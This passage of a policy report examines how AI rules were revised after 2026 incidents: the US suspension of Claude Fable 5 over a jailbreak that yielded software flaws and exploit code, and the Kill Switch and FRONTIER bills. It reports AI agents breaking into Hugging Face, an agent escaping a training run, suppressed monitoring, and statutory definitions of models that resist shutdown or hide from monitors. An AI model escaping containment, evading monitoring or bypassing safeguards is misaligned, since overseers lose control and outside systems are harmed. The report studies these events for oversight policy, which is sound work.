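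Critics also accuse governments of overreacting to a single dramatic event. Whether a strong reaction is justified depends on how much officials knew beforehand. Suppose a regulator thinks a certain kind of accident happens on average either once in 100 years or once in 10, and gives the higher rate a 20% chance. If an accident happens in the first year, that chance should rise to about 71%. If long experience had already reduced the chance to 1%, the same accident should raise it only to about 9%. A single failure of a new kind of wall, or of a new kind of AI system, can therefore justify a much larger change to the rules than a single failure of a familiar product.

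Reform can also swing back and forth. In *Best Practice Regulation*, Mumford describes a pattern in which supporters of a regulatory approach promise a great deal, the results disappoint, and a new ideal replaces it. New Zealand fits this pattern only partly. In 2004 it kept its performance-based code and repaired the system around it, much as European regulators kept their diesel emissions test and improved it.

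A few years without an accident are weak evidence that a reform worked. If an accident happens once every five years on average, there is a 37% chance that none will happen in the five years after a new law, even if the law does nothing. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad period, and a better one would probably have followed anyway. The thalidomide case is more convincing because it shows how the new review handled a dangerous product that regulators elsewhere had let through.

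These histories also don't show how often accidents lead to better rules, because they cover only cases in which the government changed something. A fair test would have to include accidents that led to no change, and few people write histories of those.

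## How AI rules have been revised after incidents

In June 2026 the United States government forced an AI model off the market and let it return within three weeks, without publishing a new rule. The break-ins by AI agents that summer led to proposals in Congress, but none had become law by early December. The European Commission and California have procedures for updating their AI laws, but neither appears to have used them in response to an incident. Developers have changed their products and practices much faster than governments have changed the rules.

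### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

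At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The department relied on export controls, which treat giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of such controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched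 off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), adds that the officials who received the warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

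Anthropic objected that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

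The objection is persuasive about the bypass itself. But Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so a wider bypass of Fable 5 could have exposed more than a similar bypass of a weaker model. That would be a reason to pause briefly while testers looked for a wider bypass, but not to leave the developer guessing what it had to fix.

### How Fable 5 came back

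Over the next two weeks, Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' tasks with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to filter out such requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says no such answer would be detailed enough to help an attacker.

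When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so the fix probably did little to limit attackers. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish the rate. If customers sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day, each additional percentage point of false positives would affect 100,000 requests.

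Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then to be of this minor kind.

Researchers from CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the review. If that account is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that officials had considered too weak to leave on the market.

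The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, but only for government-approved American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies got access. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

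For later models, Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to the most capable ones and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government had already tested Fable 5 before release, so more testing alone would not have prevented the dispute, but a faster way for officials to check a report with the people who had tested the model might have.

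The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

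Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion of the companies' proposed scale, because weaker models could do the same things. A regulator could use such a scale, but it would have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, because the proposal does not set that threshold.

### Whether any criterion changed

Officials gave different accounts of what had to happen before Fable 5 could return. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic's account is mostly about the bypass and its repair. Another developer in the same position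 would not know whether to improve its safeguards, wait for the government to secure its systems, or negotiate.

GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Sexton considers it similar in capability to Fable 5 and asks whether a call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have led to the same order. His evidence is a comparison of coding performance, not hacking. But if Anthropic's tests were right, GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, so a rule based on what the bypass exposed should have covered both models. Officials could have defended treating them differently by pointing to Fable 5's stronger hidden abilities, but they published no such reasoning.

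The unequal treatment looked worse because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That history explains why Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company, though it doesn't prove that the June directive was a punishment.

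The government handled GPT-5.6 differently again. OpenAI said the government had requested its 12-day limited release, which began on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Nobody announced a legal order, a required test or a required repair. Ten days before the directive, the president's executive order had already provided for giving trusted partners a model first, so this practice was not a lesson from Fable 5.

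The events of June therefore changed one product and probably made companies more willing to accept government requests, but they did not change any published criterion. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. The method used in June did not suit this incident, because taking GPT-5.6 away from customers would not have stopped agents that OpenAI was running internally without the usual safeguards.

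### How existing laws can change

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary law that does not require a new statute. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. An accident could also support a change, but the Commission can act without one. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

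The Commission's AI Office can also arrange updates to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers may follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a company that has signed the safety chapter should reassess its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks have changed materially, even if it involved a similar model from another developer. The Hugging Face breach could therefore have given several companies a reason to review their frameworks. The Code also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm.

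California's procedure is slower. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face breach. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model from the time of the breach would by then take only about a fifth as much compute. The legislature can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority.

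The yearly review covers the definitions of who must follow SB 53, and OpenAI already had to follow it. The breach exposed a weakness in the law's definition of a reportable incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. OpenAI might have had to report the breach under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, but that clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out.

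Officials need better information about incidents to revise the law sensibly. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. But in its lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control. Ziosi argues that California still needs to ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. A reviewer who read only the official summaries could miss some of the most informative failures of 2026.

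### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. But Lieu's copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, just after the attack ended and before OpenAI knew that the agents were responsible. As with the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, an incident drew attention to a proposal that legislators had already prepared.

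In that copy, the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies must be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and must report incidents within 15 days. If an incident occurred, the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a graduated response, starting with slowing a system down, so that officials would not have to choose between doing nothing and switching it off. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and could pay up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

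An event counts as an incident if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitoring system, pursues a goal that nobody intended, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Fox News therefore concluded that the Hugging Face breach would probably not trigger the emergency power, although the breach had helped build support for the bill.

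A lawyer for the government could dispute this, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI had lost control of its environment. But that definition does not limit the words "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym was a structured test throughout, wherever the agents went. The same argument would protect Anthropic, whose models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

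The sponsors had good reason to exclude some behavior during tests. Testers provoke sabotage and deception to find out whether a model is capable of them. If every successful attempt counted as an incident, the companies that tested most would look the most dangerous, and officials would receive many useless reports. The bill could avoid this and still cover the summer's breaches if the exclusion ended as soon as a model acted on a system outside the test.

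The bill fits some later events better. The suppressed monitoring that OpenAI reported in October is close to the bill's definition of an incident. The agent that escaped on 20 September was in a training run, and training is not obviously a structured test. In both cases, a company would have 15 days to report, but an escaped agent could do damage in far less time.

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have offered an easy basis for suspending Fable 5. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials must first find that an incident has occurred, and a model that helps a researcher find software flaws has not escaped human control. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies before any harm occurs if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. But according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, help with building a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not otherwise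 publicly available". If other models on sale could find the same flaws, the Amazon report alone would not have met that standard.

### The rewritten FRONTIER Act

When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Lori Trahan's office presented it as a response to the breach, calling the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The office's summary lists loss of control among the incidents a developer must report and, unlike SB 53, does not mention death or injury as a condition. It mentions designed evaluations only in connection with models that deceive their developers. The July bill would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, although reporting a breach does not by itself contain it.

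*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, proposed adding language on containment to the bill in August. Containment rules would address the failure more directly than a new threshold, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both large enough for the existing laws to cover them and both had test machines that could reach the internet. Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by the middle of that month the bill's Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing.

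Other critics wanted problems to reach officials sooner. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent (Fathom, 2026). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. OpenAI's experience supports both requests. Some of its staff noticed agents reaching the internet in May, seven weeks before the break-in, but nobody could have called a catastrophe imminent at that point.

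On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

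More incident reporting would help with unreported failures. The rules on AI-built models concern a danger that the summer's breaches did not directly involve. Lau and colleagues do not list Subramanyam's containment language among the changes, so it is unclear whether the rewritten bill would address a badly sealed test environment.

The November rewrite would also let states keep or adopt stronger rules than the federal ones. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. If an accident then exposed a gap in the federal definition of an incident, California could not have closed it for developers in the state.

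Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would still have to decide which rules are stronger. One law might require a report within 72 hours but only if somebody is hurt, while another allows 15 days but covers every escape. A court could reasonably consider either more protective.

Industry representatives prefer a single national standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. This objection is weaker against rules that apply only above a high compute threshold. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a proposal to block state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a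 lifetime in AI." The events of 2026 lend his point some support, because five months separated the first cases at Anthropic from OpenAI's September escape, and the companies' test procedures had changed in between.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic's changes after the Fable 5 suspension concerned jailbreaks. Besides the new classifier, it launched a programme for security researchers to submit possible bypasses and began setting up a team to monitor these reports around the clock. These measures fit the problem well because outside researchers can now report weaknesses to people who understand the model, and the company can answer officials sooner.

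Anthropic's own break-ins had a different cause, which was that the test machines had unintended internet access. Delaying the training of its next model gives staff time to improve their procedures, but it does not remove that access. Checking the machines for internet access before each test is the more relevant precaution.

OpenAI tightened its security after July, and the escape of 20 September was a rough test of those changes. If California's allegations are accurate, OpenAI had become much better at noticing an escape but still had no automatic way to end one.

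OpenAI's pilot programme for outside investigators addresses another weakness, because the team OpenAI invited in after the July breach could not examine the warnings from May. Both companies could easily drop their new practices, because no law made them permanent. A regulator could make the successful practices conditions of a licence, starting with automatic shutdown when a model reaches an unauthorised address.

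### Designing a procedure for revision

The existing and proposed procedures differ most in when officials can act and how long an emergency order lasts.

| Instrument | When officials can restrict a model | Who investigates | How coverage rules change | When restrictions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 | National security concern, with no published threshold | Anthropic, with Amazon and CAISI | No published rule to change | No published date; lifted after 18 days |
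| EU AI Act | Serious systemic risk or a breach of duties | Commission | Delegated act, then three to six months for objections | No fixed period |
| California SB 53 | No power to stop a release | State officials | Yearly recommendations, then a new law | Not applicable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident outside structured testing | Department of Homeland Security | Updated every year by rule | No fixed period |
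| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Verification organisation, then Secretary of Commerce | Officials can raise thresholds by rule | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |

A review of the rules should require less evidence than an order to stop a model, because an unnecessary review does much less harm. Unauthorised access to any outside system would be a workable trigger for a review, even if nobody was hurt and even if the model was under test. This trigger would have applied to the summer's main breaches. Companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents in September, so officials could not investigate every case in depth. Short reports on all cases and full investigations of a few would be more realistic.

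The choice of investigator matters because both the developer and any agency that approved the model have reputations to protect. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft, so it can criticise the agency that does. AI has no equivalent. In November more than two dozen members of the House formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly, using contacts in industry and intelligence, but a caucus cannot compel a company to hand over its records. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue subpoenas and inspect a company's premises. However, the department would also give the emergency orders, so it might be reluctant to find that one was a mistake.

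Faster changes are not always better. Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks, and a narrow technical fix like this can be withdrawn if it blocks too many harmless requests. A change to a compute threshold affects every developer, including some that have already started training, so developers should have a chance to comment. A regulator could adopt a temporary rule within days of an incident and let it lapse unless a slower process confirmed it. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to regular revision, because officials would have to update its coverage every year and could extend or narrow it.

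Models already on sale are a separate problem, because a weakness found in one may exist in others, as Anthropic's comparison of eight models showed. If officials had made the same comparison before the directive, they would have had to decide whether the finding justified withdrawing several products or none. Neither House bill requires such a comparison, though it takes far less work than a full evaluation. The EU gave developers two more years to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply with its rules, but a grace period that long would outlast many models. For models with open weights, retesting can only help defenders learn what to prepare for.

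Emergency restrictions need an end date and a way to end sooner. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible". An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, but a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer in that time, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

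The FRONTIER Act might have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because it requires each order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them. Anthropic would then have known on the first day whether a new classifier would be enough. The Act's 45-day limit would not have shortened the controls, which lasted only 18 days.

Both House bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. California's first recommendations on its definitions are due on 1 January 2027.
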